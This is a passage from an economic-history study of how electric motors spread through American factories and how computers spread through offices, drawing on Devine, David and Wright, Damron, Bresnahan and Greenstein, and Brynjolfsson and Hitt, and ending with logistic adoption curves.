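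The earlier change from water to steam power had brought no comparable change in layout. Manufacturers took some time to see that layout was the main benefit of electricity. Devine puts the cost of energy for driving machinery at between 0.5 and 3 percent of the total cost of production, so saving a quarter of it cut total cost by less than 1 percent. The engineer Francis Crocker told a meeting in 1901 that firms often reported 20 or 30 percent more output after electrifying, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. A 20 percent increase cuts the cost of labor and capital per unit by a sixth. Samuel Vauclain of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

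Surveys directed by the economist Harry Jerome, published in 1934 as *Mechanization in Industry*, help explain gains of that size. He estimated that moving materials accounted for over a fifth of the average factory's wage bill. Firms that arranged their machines in the order of production reduced this work because materials no longer had to double back. However, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) points out that much of the new handling machinery Jerome recorded did not itself depend on electricity.

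### When unit drive became common

Nobody collected comprehensive figures on which factories used group drive and which used unit drive, so Devine had to infer when unit drive became common. Engineers debated the two systems from 1895, and a General Electric engineer, F. H. Penney, was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926. The machine tools available also limited the use of unit drive. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models for it, and a 1928 textbook described the built-in motor as only a trend. From this evidence, and from the late arrival of cheap utility power, Devine concluded that unit drive became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War.

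The horsepower figures support him. Motor and engine capacity per unit of capital in manufacturing barely changed between 1889 and 1909, slipped a little by 1919, then rose by more than a third over the next ten years. A shift to unit drive should produce such a rise because it needs much more motor capacity for the same work. Part of the rise, however, came from factories buying power from utilities, which lowered their capital because they no longer needed their own generating plant.

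### Why owners waited

David and Wright attribute the delay mainly to steam and water plant that still worked. The owner of a working factory compares its running costs with the full cost of a new one, including construction. Suppose a steam-driven factory spends 90 cents a unit on wages, fuel and materials, and an electric one would spend 80 cents plus 15 cents to pay for the building and machines. The steam owner would lose 5 cents a unit by switching. But someone without a factory would choose electricity unless the building and machines for a steam factory cost less than 5 cents a unit. This economic reason for delay would have applied to any better technology that needed a new building.

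Many owners compromised by adding electric motors to their existing equipment. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron 2025) uses North Carolina labor department reports to study the state's factories between 1905 and 1926. Fully electric cotton mills had a much larger lead in output per worker over non-electric mills than mills that combined electricity with steam or water did. This comparison is between different mills, so better management in the fully electric ones may account for part of the gap.

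The price and reach of utility power had technical and institutional causes. One technical cause was that the steam turbine became the utilities' main source of power only around 1917. Until then, most factories with electric motors generated their own current, which many small firms could not afford to do. In 1909, 64 percent of factory motor capacity ran on electricity generated on site, but by 1919, 57 percent ran on purchased power.

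The institutional obstacle to regional networks was local regulation. Each town council had authority only within its borders, so a utility that wanted to serve a whole region had to deal with many councils. New York and Wisconsin put electric utilities under state commissions in 1907, and many other states followed. David and Wright argue that this let utilities largely escape municipal control and made it easier for holding companies that ran regional networks to attract investment. The larger networks had lower costs, and real rates fell substantially after 1914–1917. These changes came at the same time as the turbine, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the fall in rates.

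Damron found that North Carolina factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those over 70 kilometres away, but factories between 30 and 70 kilometres away were not. In 1912, large parts of the state were far from any transmission line.

New buildings and machines posed technical problems that took years to solve. Getting the full gain from unit drive required a single-storey plant laid out in the order of production, and often machines designed around their own motors. Few owners would have rebuilt on that scale without strong demand and easy credit, and David and Wright note that the investment climate of the 1920s provided both. Damron found that corporations were much more likely to electrify than partnerships or sole owners, mostly because corporations had more capital.

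Know-how was also scarce. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free, which suggests that many customers could not have done this work themselves. Devine observes that the gains from unit drive depended on applying it intelligently. The obstacle was partly institutional, since utilities, equipment makers and technical societies had to train engineers and spread their experience.

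### Differences between industries

Goldfarb (2005), in *Diffusion of general-purpose technologies*, attributes more of the delay to technical difficulty. He studied the adoption of electric motors in American urban transit, printing and paper making between 1880 and 1930. For each industry, he identified when engineers found a workable electric solution to a particular problem and compared adoption before and after. He found that long lags resulted from the difficulty of the application, and that firms generally adopted a solution quickly once it existed. He contrasts this with explanations based on costly adaptation by users or the slow spread of information.

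Printing, papermaking and street railways needed different things from a motor. A printing press needs clean, steady power at a controllable speed. Even early motors could supply this, and printing used mostly electric power by 1900. In a paper machine, a continuous wet sheet passes through many sections, and it tears if their speeds don't match closely. It was hard to match the speeds of separate motors this closely. Street railways needed a motor that could survive under a moving car. After Frank Sprague's line opened in Richmond, Virginia, in 1888, electric cars replaced horses in most cities within about fifteen years.

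Goldfarb's account fits the long debate over machine tools. It also agrees with *How They Won the Market*, an article on the engineering history website ETHW, which says that where steam was already established, electric drives could hardly compete on energy costs and had to do something steam could not easily do. However, if a historian identifies a workable solution partly by the orders that followed it, the finding that adoption was then rapid is partly circular. Three industries are also a small sample, and transit had no factory buildings to replace.

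### Fast gains near cheap power

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, challenge the idea that productivity gains had to wait for factories to reorganize. They think electricity was too expensive or unavailable for most potential users in the early decades. If so, firms with cheap power should have gained early.

They assembled census figures for 142 industries in 134 mostly urban areas from 1890 to 1940, which cover between a third and a half of US manufacturing. To measure access to cheap power, they took a 1912 map of large hydroelectric plants and noted whether each county's centre lay within 70 kilometres of one. They also recorded how much power each industry had used in 1890, before electricity reached most factories, since heavy users stood to gain most. The statistical model, which they estimated separately for each census year, is:

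growth in log output per worker since 1890 = γ × (industry's 1890 power use per unit of output) × (1 if near hydropower, 0 if not) + industry effect + county effect

The industry effect removes anything that helped an industry in every county, and the county effect removes anything that helped every industry in a county. Ice making, for example, used a lot of power. If clothing making used little, γ is positive when ice makers pulled further ahead of clothing makers in counties near hydropower than in other counties. A county's wealth or fast growth alone cannot produce this result, because it would raise both industries.

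Fiszbein and colleagues found that being near hydropower had raised output per worker by 4 percent by 1900 in an industry at the 75th percentile of 1890 power use, relative to one at the 25th. No such gap existed in 1880. It grew to about 11 percent by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. When they compared industries without using location, however, they found no clear gain until 1930, much as earlier studies had. They concluded that the gains came quickly wherever cheap power was available and that the national delay mostly reflected a lack of access.

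Industries that used a lot of power also reorganized early in places near hydropower. Within about ten years, they had more capital per worker, fewer skilled craftsmen, more low-skill production workers and a wider range of occupations. This is hard to reconcile with the view that factories needed decades to learn how to use electricity.

The estimate for 1900 is less certain than the one for 1920. Some plants on the 1912 map did not exist in 1900. When the economists instead used 44 stations recorded in the 1900 census, the results were much noisier and showed gains only by 1920. The data include local electricity use only for 1920, so nobody can check how much electricity these industries used when the first gains appeared.

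The effect also seems surprisingly large. By 1920, proximity to hydropower had raised both electricity use and productivity in power-intensive industries by about 10 percent relative to other industries. The cotton mills Damron studied gained only about that much productivity from adopting electricity. A 10 percent increase in electricity use seems unlikely to raise productivity as much as adopting electricity did, so the measure of proximity probably also captures other advantages of these places.

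The effects of cheap power also varied with the size of firms. In industries where firms had been large in 1890, output per worker rose early and employment grew little. Where firms had been small, output and employment both grew strongly, but productivity did not rise significantly until 1940. Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that large firms faced less competition and so used cheaper energy to raise their profit margins instead of expanding. Alternatively, large firms may have been better able to afford to rebuild.

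### What individual mills gained

Damron's data come closest to following individual factories through electrification. His cotton panel contains 5,426 yearly reports from 714 mills. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent by 1926. Electric mills produced 13 percent more per worker than other mills, and their total factor productivity was 12 percent higher. Damron also compared each mill with itself before and after electrification, using as a benchmark mills whose electrification status did not change in the same years. Relative to that benchmark, output per worker rose by 10 percent and total factor productivity by 9 percent.

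The mills added horsepower and spindles per worker, but this accounts for little of the gain, most of which Damron attributes to rearranging the machines. The records do not confirm some other benefits that engineers had promised. Electric mills were no more likely to run a night shift, and the value of their output per pound of cotton did not rise significantly, which suggests that they were not making better cloth. The reports did not include figures for time lost to repairs, so the claims about downtime remain untested.

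In industries other than textiles, furniture and tobacco, electric factories produced over 30 percent more per worker than others in the same industry and year. But when Damron followed 1,140 of these plants from 1915 to 1920, the gain from switching was smaller. He takes this as a sign that established plants could not get the full benefit without rebuilding. Selection is another explanation, since well-run firms may have adopted electricity sooner and been more productive anyway. His figures cannot fully separate the two explanations.

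The studies differ on which workers lost ground. In Damron's mills, daily wages rose 4.5 percent for the highest-paid men and 3.5 percent for the highest-paid women, but did not rise for the lowest-paid workers. He thinks this is consistent with electricity replacing unskilled workers who handled materials. Fiszbein and colleagues found that low-skill production jobs grew as a share of the workforce and craft jobs shrank. The findings may differ because the studies cover different places and industries. The records may also contribute, since Damron had data on wages but not occupations, and Fiszbein and colleagues relied on occupations.

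### Sudden for a plant, slow for a sector

A new factory could use electric power from the start. Engineers designed the Columbia cotton mill in South Carolina around electric power in 1893, partly because the river bank was too steep for water wheels to drive the machinery directly. The mill was running in 1894. General Electric had to build alternating-current motors for it that were at least six times as powerful as any the company had made. General Electric's proposal was the most expensive the owners received, but it put the motors on the ceiling, out of the way, and avoided sparks that could set lint on fire. The economic historian Richard Du Boff, who used this mill as an example in 1967, thought that textile firms electrified early where power was cheap.

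But a new plant could adopt only the best arrangement available when it was built. The Columbia mill opened with group drive, and Ford's Highland Park plant in Detroit, one of the most advanced factories in the world just before the First World War, still used a mixture of group and unit drive. Using unit drive throughout a plant became realistic for most industries only once suitable machine tools and cheap purchased power were available. The best arrangement available to new plants therefore improved gradually, even though any one plant could adopt it in a year or two.

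The sector as a whole moved more slowly for the reason given in the cost example, and Devine's horsepower figures allow a rough check of this. The capacity of steam engines and other non-electric drive in US factories rose from about 9 million horsepower in 1899 to about 14 million in 1909, stayed there until 1919, and fell below 10 million by 1929. Between 1899 and 1909 owners added more non-electric than electric capacity, so old plant cannot fully explain the delay. Many owners chose steam for new plant although group drive was already on the market, which supports the argument of Fiszbein and colleagues about access to cheap power. After 1909 almost all the net growth was electric, and owners did not retire the older equipment in quantity until the 1920s, which is consistent with David and Wright's account.

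Du Boff noted that factories used a larger share of their steam engines' capacity than of their motors', so horsepower overstates electricity's share of the actual work. The figures for non-electric capacity mostly avoid this problem. However, they are net totals, and some owners must have been installing steam engines while others scrapped them.

Conversion of existing factories probably explains only a small part of the productivity surge of the 1920s. A 9 percent gain, as in Damron's mills, equals less than two years of growth at the rate US manufacturing then achieved. The rest must have come from new plants, from later improvements in plants already electrified, and from changes that had little to do with electricity.

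### What factory records cannot show

The census recorded the horsepower of motors but not how factories arranged them, and the individual factory returns for these decades no longer exist. Researchers have only summary tables and a few state collections. Damron can tell whether a mill used electricity, and whether it also used steam or water, but not whether its motors turned long shafts or single machines. Nobody can therefore directly measure how much more a factory gained from unit drive than from group drive.

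The engineers who described the shop floor often worked for companies that sold electric equipment. Penney worked for General Electric, and the engineer who said customers saved more than his firm had promised worked for Crocker-Wheeler. Firms with disappointing conversions had little reason to present papers about them. Crocker's figure of 20 to 30 percent is therefore best read as what a successful conversion could achieve.

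The effects of electricity are also hard to separate from those of other changes in the same factories. Devine recounts that during the early 1920s Henry Ford brought mines, lumber, glass, shipping and rail freight under his own control. In five years he cut the time it took to turn ore in the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4 and eliminated over 200 million dollars of inventories. The historian Alfred Chandler credited salaried managers with gains of this kind across American industry. If a firm installed unit drive, an assembly line and a new set of managers at about the same time, its accounts would show only the combined rise in output.

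Comparisons between factories can also mislead about the whole industry. Damron compared electric mills with other mills. If the electric mills took customers from steam-driven mills, and those mills kept most of their workers while selling less, the gap in output per worker would widen by more than the industry's average rose. The comparison could also understate the industry's gain, because steam-driven mills that closed under the competition would drop out of his sample, and their workers might move to more productive mills.

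## Firm and office records of computing

Histories and surveys of business computing suggest that computers took many years to change offices, as electric motors did to change factories, mostly because offices had to change their procedures. An office that buys a computer has no line shafts to remove or building to rebuild, so this slow change is evidence that old plant was not the main reason factories electrified slowly.

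### A revolution without a date

Writers who describe a computer revolution have dated it to the electronic machines of the 1940s, the microprocessor of 1971 or the personal computers of the 1980s. Historians of computing mostly avoid choosing one date. Michael Mahoney, a historian at Princeton, argued in *The Histories of Computing(s)* (2005) that the computer has no single history, because what a stored-program machine does depends on the programs people write for it. Scientists, managers and military planners each adopted it for their own purposes. Mahoney thought it misleading to ask what impact the computer had on business, as if engineers had finished the machine before businesses began using it.

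Thomas Haigh and Paul Ceruzzi organized *A New History of Modern Computing* (2021) around a similar idea. Most of their chapters describe the computer becoming something new for a new group of users. The computer began as an instrument for scientific calculation. During the 1950s manufacturers added magnetic tape and better printers, and companies bought computers to process payrolls and bills. In the 1960s airlines began using them to take reservations, and time-sharing let many people use one machine at once through terminals. Hobbyists bought small machines from the mid-1970s, and offices bought them in large numbers after IBM introduced its personal computer in 1981. In the 1990s the spread of the internet let the general public use computers to publish and communicate.

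The older uses mostly continued alongside the new ones. Mainframes, the large central computers, lost much of their share of American computer investment between 1970 and the mid-1980s. But *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1996) shows that the central computing departments of large organizations relied heavily on them throughout the 1980s. An engineer with his own workstation would therefore have dated the computer revolution very differently from a clerk in a bank's head office.

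Organizing a history by groups of users almost guarantees many transitions, and such a history cannot show how much any of them added to output. But it explains why studies give different starting dates for computing, since each proposed date marks when a usable machine reached one of these groups.

### Life insurers and their punched cards

JoAnne Yates, a historian at MIT's management school, followed American life insurers through several of these changes in *Structuring the Information Age* (2005). Insurers make a good case because their product is largely a record. A policy can run for fifty years, during which the company has to bill premiums, credit dividends, track loans and calculate the reserves it needs for future claims. Insurers began using punched-card tabulators in the 1890s, first for statistics and later also for billing and accounting. Different departments often kept separate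 decks of cards on the same policyholders.

Insurers were interested in electronic computers before anyone could buy one. Edmund Berkeley of Prudential promoted them in the 1940s, and in 1948 the Society of Actuaries set up a committee to study what computers could do. The committee's 1952 report favoured combining jobs that separate departments did from separate files, so that one run through the records would handle several of them. Metropolitan Life received a UNIVAC, one of the first commercial computers, in 1954.

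Most companies made more modest changes. Many rented the IBM 650, which could read and punch cards and so fitted easily into their tabulator rooms. They moved their card jobs to it one by one and usually kept the existing division of work between departments. Yates attributes this to half a century of practice with tabulators. Managers thought of the computer as a faster tabulator, the staff knew card methods, and IBM already supplied the card equipment. Users also influenced makers, since insurers had earlier pressed for tabulators that could print.

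Some insurers tried to combine their files early, and in 1962 IBM released a ready-made program that did much of this for smaller companies. Other insurers kept converting files and procedures through the 1960s and 1970s. Although the industry had been eager for computers, the change in procedures took up to about twenty-five years, counted from 1954.

The insurers' caution may have been reasonable. Early computers broke down often, and a company that lost track of its policies while rebuilding its files would have been in serious trouble. The history of one industry cannot show how firms without tabulators would have behaved, but it does show that enthusiasm and money were not enough to make the change quick.

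### Users as inventors

Bresnahan and Greenstein call the insurers' work co-invention, meaning the experiments and discoveries by which users make a technology valuable, as distinct from the original invention by its makers. A bank that buys a mainframe has only a means of handling records. It co-invents when it works out how to run a network of cash machines, or a call centre whose staff can settle questions about accounts. Users tend to develop such applications only after considerable experience with simpler ones, such as automating existing paperwork.

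To see what slows co-invention, the two economists studied the move from mainframes to client-server systems, which began in the late 1980s. In a mainframe system, one central computer runs most of the programs, and staff reach it through terminals. A client-server system divides the work between machines on a network. For example, a clerk enters a new employee's details on a personal computer, the client, which sends them to another computer, the server, to update the personnel file. Supporters expected the new systems to combine the mainframe's power with the personal computer's ease of use, and the trade press forecast a quick change. The change quickly affected mainframe makers, whose sales, profits and market value fell dramatically, but their customers switched much more slowly.

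Bresnahan and Greenstein used annual surveys by a market research firm, Computer Intelligence Infocorp. They selected 12,545 establishments that had a mainframe in 1989, mostly the data centres of large organizations, and followed them to the end of 1994. The sample covered close to 60 percent of such establishments in the United States. Client-server systems had no agreed definition, so they inferred the move to client-server from changes in hardware. They counted an establishment as starting the move when it first raised its server capacity above the 1988 level, and as finishing when it removed its last mainframe. Their broad definition of a server included every minicomputer and workstation under the data centre's control, while the narrow one required the machine to be running particular software.

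| Year | Started (broad definition) | Started (narrow definition) | Removed last mainframe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 2,490 | 1,302 | 0 |
| 1990 | 1,702 | 949 | 236 |
| 1991 | 995 | 697 | 325 |
| 1992 | 779 | 557 | 359 |
| 1993 | 774 | 606 | 516 |
| 1994 | 775 | 1,205 | 421 |
| Total | 7,515 | 5,316 | 1,857 |
| Share of sample | 60% | 42% | 15% |

The totals are somewhat low because 2,549 establishments left the surveys before the end, but the broad definition probably counts some workstations that engineers used on their own. Either way, far more establishments had begun to switch than had finished.

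Total mainframe capacity was still growing in the early 1990s, though more slowly. Expansion at existing sites added about 30 percent a year to the stock in the mid-1980s and about 15 percent by the mid-1990s. Managers put new work on servers and left much of the old work on mainframes. Similarly, American factory owners after 1909 added electric motors but kept their steam engines.

### Which users moved late

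The establishments differed greatly in how long they took. Bresnahan and Greenstein related this time to the software each establishment had reported in 1989, its size, its industry and its ties to suppliers. Scientific and engineering users moved first. An establishment where a quarter of the listed programs were scientific would start about 13 percent sooner than one with basic system software in their place. It would start more than 25 percent sooner than one that ran standard business programs or had written much of its own complex software.

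Industries followed much the same pattern. Oil and gas, chemicals, and computer and instrument makers were among the early switchers, which made up roughly 20 percent of establishments. Banks, insurers, brokers, business services, and state and local governments were among the last, a group of perhaps 45 percent. An engineer who moves a simulation to a new machine mostly has to check that the answers are right, but a bank's account system serves tellers, cash machines, auditors and customers at once, and changing it may mean changing what all of them do. The two economists concluded that the establishments with the most to gain in the long run were the slowest to switch.

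The surveys do not show that the largest organizations were the slowest to move, even though they had the most to redesign. Neither the power of an establishment's mainframes nor their number beyond the first predicted delay, and the results for sites with only one mainframe were mixed. Organizations tended to move later when the computer was more closely tied to their daily work, so a big research centre could move before a much smaller insurance broker. The comparison leaves out very small firms, because every establishment in the sample had owned a mainframe.

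Two other popular explanations at the time were that customers could not escape IBM and the other mainframe makers, and that computer departments obstructed change to protect their own position. Sites with close ties to a mainframe maker did start later, but they did not finish later. Among sites with complex systems, those that wrote more of their software in-house also started later, and a 25-percentage-point increase in the in-house share lengthened the expected wait by 10 to 15 percent. That share had no clear effect on when those sites removed their last mainframe. A department protecting its position would presumably have delayed the finish too, whereas one that had to rewrite unusual programs would start late and then proceed. This argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited because only 15 percent of establishments had finished by 1994.

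Software from independent firms that ran on only one make of mainframe delayed the completion of the move to new systems. Small software firms with few customers often found it uneconomic to rewrite their products for these systems, while IBM and the other large suppliers rewrote theirs. Some of the delay was therefore outside the user's control.

### What large firms gained

Surveys of machines show when firms changed their equipment but not whether they produced more as a result. Two early studies of about 60 business units in the early 1980s found no sign that computers added to output. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) examined growth at 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994.

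The method, which Brynjolfsson and Hitt's 2000 draft of *Computing Productivity* sets out in detail, is growth accounting for single firms. They calculated each firm's total factor productivity growth from its value added, meaning its sales less what it bought from other firms, but left computers out of its capital. Then they estimated how the result varied with the growth of the firm's computer capital:

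growth not explained by labor and ordinary capital = constant + β × growth of computer capital + error

If computers added only enough output to cover their cost, β would equal their cost as a share of output. Suppose a firm has value added of $1 billion and its computers cost $10 million a year, or 1 percent of that. With β at 0.01, a 10 percent increase in computers raises output by 0.1 percent, or $1 million, which is what the extra computers cost. With β at 0.05, the same increase raises output by $5 million.

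Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that computers earned about the normal return when they compared each year with the one before. When they compared years that were five to seven apart, the estimated contribution of computers was up to five times greater. They attribute the difference to complementary investments, such as retraining staff and reorganizing work, which take firms several years.

They illustrate this with a case from Diewert and Smith (1994). A wholesaler computerized its inventory management and then reorganized how it handled stock. Its total factor productivity grew by more than 9 percent a quarter, but its total inventory barely changed because it used the saving to carry many more products. Someone who looked only at total inventory would have concluded that the computers had achieved nothing.

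Part of what looks like a high long-run return on computers is a return on spending for training and reorganization, which a firm's accounts mostly treat as ordinary expenses instead of investment. A dollar spent on computers alone therefore did not necessarily bring in five dollars.

Another difficulty is that estimates of a firm's computer stock are rough. Over one year the errors may be as large as the true change in the stock, which pushes the estimated effect towards zero. Over seven years the true change is usually much larger than the errors. The estimated effect would then rise with the length of the comparison even if the gains had arrived at once. This would weaken the case for a delay more than the case for large returns, because the longer comparisons would be more reliable. Firms that are growing for other reasons may also buy more computers, which could inflate the long-run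 estimate.

The estimated size of the effect also changed between versions of the work. Long-run benefits were two to eight times the short-run ones according to AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox*, a summary of a 1998 article. They were two to five times as large in the 2000 draft, which covered 600 firms, and up to five times as large in the published paper. The finding that returns rise over time looks fairly solid, but the multiple does not. Seven years is the longest comparison possible with data from 1987 to 1994, not an estimate of how long the adjustment takes, so returns may have kept rising after that.

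### Computers and the organization of work

The results for growth do not show directly that firms reorganized. Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt looked for direct evidence in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002). They combined data on computers in several hundred large US firms with mid-1990s surveys covering, for example, the use of self-managing teams and how much say employees had over their own work. Firms with more computers tended to give line workers broader jobs and more decisions to make, and to employ more skilled staff. Productivity was also higher in firms that combined computers with the new forms of organization.

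In *Beyond the Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1998) call computers a catalyst for bigger changes. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, firms that paired information technology with decentralized work were about 5 percent more productive than firms that did neither. Firms that bought computers without changing how they worked could end up worse off than if they had bought none. That would help explain why early studies found so little benefit, since an average over all firms would mix gains with losses.

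The surveys recorded each firm's organization only in the mid-1990s, near or after the end of the computer data, so they cannot show whether firms reorganized after buying computers. Well-managed firms may have been better at both, a problem Damron also had with his electric mills. The 5 percent gain is also smaller than his estimate for mills that electrified, but it comes from comparing existing firms and so gives little indication of what a firm built around computers might achieve.

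### Personal computers and particular tasks

Computers could also spread through an office without making any given job much faster. David and Wright blame this partly on the personal computer's design. Its makers sold it as a machine for any purpose, which David and Wright argue weakened the link between the machine and its users' productivity.

The main example is the dedicated word processor, a computer built only for producing documents. Offices bought these in the 1970s to turn out contracts, purchase orders and insurance forms from stored text, usually where such work kept more than one person busy full-time. The makers supplied only their own software and could not keep up with what customers wanted. In the mid-1980s, personal computers displaced dedicated word processors fairly quickly because they were more flexible and worked with the same printers. Specialized systems for other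 tasks were displaced in a similar way.

The new machines also created work. Staff began to produce typeset documents and illustrated presentations, which looked better but did little to change how the office was organized. Many personal computers spent much of their time imitating simple terminals connected to a mainframe, which used only a small part of their capacity. Firms also had to provide more and more support for users. In 1987, while firms were buying these machines, the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, as David (2000) recounts in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*.

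David and Wright compare this stage with group drive, when owners added motors to factories without reorganizing them. They expected larger gains once firms networked devices built for particular tasks, such as the scanners already used in supermarkets. These devices would be the counterpart of unit drive.

The comparison is suggestive, but nobody has measured what offices would have gained by keeping their specialized machines. David and Wright say there is no basis yet for calling the choice a mistake, for firms or for society. Customers abandoned word-processing machines partly because they could not adapt, so keeping specialized machines would also have caused delays. Flexible machines also brought some benefits that were hard to measure, such as a wider range of services to customers.

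### Why rewriting software did not remove the delay

The factory owner had to redesign buildings, the arrangement of machines and the handling of materials. Offices had to redesign files, forms, job descriptions and the rules about who could approve what. David's list of changes for any general-purpose technology also includes workforce skills, new kinds of legal property and new habits of mind, and he thinks that such changes typically take decades. Factories and offices also face much the same decision about whether to replace something that still works, such as a steam engine with years of life left or an old payroll program that runs reliably.

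Offices did not adjust much faster than factories, even though a firm can copy a program at almost no cost and revise it more easily than it can alter a building. One reason is that equipment was only a small part of the expense. By Bresnahan and Greenstein's figures, hardware accounted for between a fifth and a quarter of the typical central computing budget, so halving its price would cut the budget by 10 to 13 percent. Most of the rest went on people, programs and upkeep, which did not get cheaper nearly as fast.

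Programs also contain the organization's procedures. Anyone replacing one has to find out what it does, including the exceptions that staff added over the years, and decide which exceptions to keep. Other programs that share its data may need rewriting as well. In the early 1990s most programmers at these sites knew mainframes, while those who knew the new systems were scarcer and cost more.

Firms also had to keep the business running while they changed over. Many ran the old and new systems side by side until they trusted the new one, which could mean paying twice for machines and software costing hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Bresnahan and Greenstein interpreted their statistical model as showing that the switch got easier with time, but long overlaps became more common in their raw counts. Among the switches they could classify, server capacity rose a full year before mainframe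 capacity fell in 24 percent of cases in 1988–90 and 50 percent in 1992–94. This may only mean that more difficult sites had begun to switch.

The ease of changing software could even help preserve old procedures. A firm that did not want to rethink its work could buy a program that made a personal computer behave like the terminal it had replaced, much as the Ponemah mill had put electric motors where its steam engines had stood. Insurers had similarly programmed their first computers in the 1950s to do the work of tabulators.

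Offices also had to make such changes more than once. A factory laid out for unit drive could keep the same basic arrangement for decades, but a firm that had finished moving from cards to mainframes soon had to adapt to terminals, then personal computers, then networks. Life insurers were among the first commercial buyers of computers in the 1950s, and some forty years later they were among the last to give up their mainframes because so much of their work depended on those machines.

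## Adoption statistics

Adoption statistics cover more than the history of a single industry such as life insurance. At each date, they measure the share of possible users who have a technology, or the share of some task that the technology performs. People who call a technology's arrival gradual or sudden usually have this evidence in mind.

### The S-shaped curve

A graph of adoption over time usually rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling. Economists most often describe this shape with the logistic curve:

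share in year t = K ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (t − m)))

K is the ceiling, m is the year in which the share reaches half the ceiling, and b sets the speed. On a logistic curve, the odds of use grow by the same percentage every year. If the ceiling is 100 percent and 20 percent of factories use a machine, the odds are 1 to 4. The share rises at a rate of b × share × (1 − share ÷ K) per year, which is small at the start because there are few users and at the end because few potential users remain.

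Economics Observatory's *How do new technologies spread across the global economy* gives two common explanations for the S-shaped adoption curve. The first is that potential users do not know about the technology. If they learn of it from existing users, adoption spreads fastest when there are many existing users and many potential ones. The second is that users differ in how much they would gain. If a few would gain a lot, a few almost nothing, and most something in between, then as the price falls steadily, adoption is slow until the price is low enough for the large middle group to benefit. Both explanations produce nearly the same curve, so a good fit does not show which is right.

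The economist Zvi Griliches made the logistic curve standard with his 1957 study of hybrid corn in the United States. He found that regions differed in when adoption began, how fast it proceeded and the level at which it stopped, and he traced much of this to differences in profit. Jovanovic and Rousseau cite his remark that hybrid corn was a method of inventing, since breeders had to develop a separate variety for each locality. Part of the lag in a given state was therefore the time breeders took to develop seed suited to its farms.

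### Electric motors in American factories

David (1990) and David and Wright give the usual shares for factory electrification: less than 5 percent in 1899, just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. David counted both primary motors, which ran on current from a utility, and secondary motors, which ran on the factory's own current. Devine's horsepower figures, which count the same motors, work out to 4.8, 53.1 and 78.4 percent for those years. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because David and Wright, like Devine, relied on data from the historian Richard Du Boff.

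If electric drive had a 5 percent share in 1899 and a 50 percent share in 1919, with a ceiling of 100 percent, its odds were 1 to 19 in 1899 and even in 1919. This implies that the odds grew by about 16 percent a year, which makes b about 0.147. Ten more years at that rate give odds of 4.4 to 1, or a share of 81 percent in 1929, close to the actual figure. The curve takes about 30 years to go from 10 to 90 percent and rises 3.7 percentage points a year at its midpoint.

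In 1899 the same curve climbs by only 0.7 points a year. A straight line from zero in 1883, the probable year of the first factory motor, through 5 percent in 1899 would put electricity at half of factory drive in 2043. By 1919 the share was rising about five times as fast, but b is the same in both years. A logistic curve looks flat early on and steep in the middle even if nothing about the process has changed, so the faster rise does not require a recent cause such as the war.

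The table compares Devine's figures with this curve and with a second curve, discussed below, that has a lower ceiling. All figures are percentages of factory drive.

| Year | Electric motors, from Devine's data | Curve with a ceiling of 100 | Curve with a ceiling of 88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1899 | 4.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 1909 | 24.7 | 19 | 22 |
| 1919 | 53.1 | 50 | 55 |
| 1929 | 78.4 | 81 | 79 |
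| 1939 | 86.1 | 95 | 86 |

The first curve is close to the recorded figure for 1929 but nine percentage points too high for 1939. Devine wrote in 1982 that motors still accounted for only a little over 85 percent of the capacity for driving machinery, so the true ceiling was probably well below 100 percent. The second curve, fitted to the five censuses from 1899 to 1939, stays within about three percentage points of the recorded figures. It rises from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling in about 27 years.

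Nobody in 1900 could have known how fast motors would spread or what share of factory drive they would eventually provide. A logistic curve fitted to the 1889 and 1899 figures would have predicted that motors would provide half of factory drive by 1909, about a decade too early. With a different type of curve, the early record could also have supported a forecast of 2043.

Electricity's share rose by 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919 and by 25 points in the following decade, so a faster rise in this share does not explain the exceptional productivity of the 1920s.

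### Electricity and information technology

Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of a technological era to the year when the technology reaches 1 percent use in the median sector. By this rule, the electrical era began in 1894 and the information-technology era in 1971. They end an era when the adoption curve flattens, which happened in about 1929 for electricity. Information technology was still spreading when their data ended in the early 2000s, so they expected its era to last longer than electricity's 35 years.

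Electricity also spread more evenly across sectors than information technology. All fifteen manufacturing sectors in the sample adopted it at about the same time, and differences among them were widest around 1919. Of 62 sectors in the information technology era, six already had more than 5 percent of their capital in computing equipment and software by 1975, while some made no substantial use of either until after 1985. In both eras, the sectors that led early mostly kept their lead. The correlation between sector rankings twenty years apart was 0.74 for electricity (1909 to 1929) and 0.73 for information technology (1981 to 2001).

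Their conclusion that electricity spread faster and more broadly than information technology depends partly on the measures they used. They measured electricity by its share of factory horsepower, which can approach 100 percent, and information technology by its share of all capital, including buildings, which will never come close to that. If the ceiling for computing equipment were 10 percent of capital, a sector at 1 percent would already be a tenth of the way there, while a factory sector with 1 percent of its horsepower electrified would have barely begun. Starting each era at the same fraction of its ceiling would probably put the start of the computer era before 1971 and make its spread look even slower.

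The choice of sectors also favours electricity, because the electricity figures cover only manufacturing, while those for information technology cover the whole economy. Electricity adoption would look much less uniform if the comparison included farms, only about a tenth of which had electric service in 1930.

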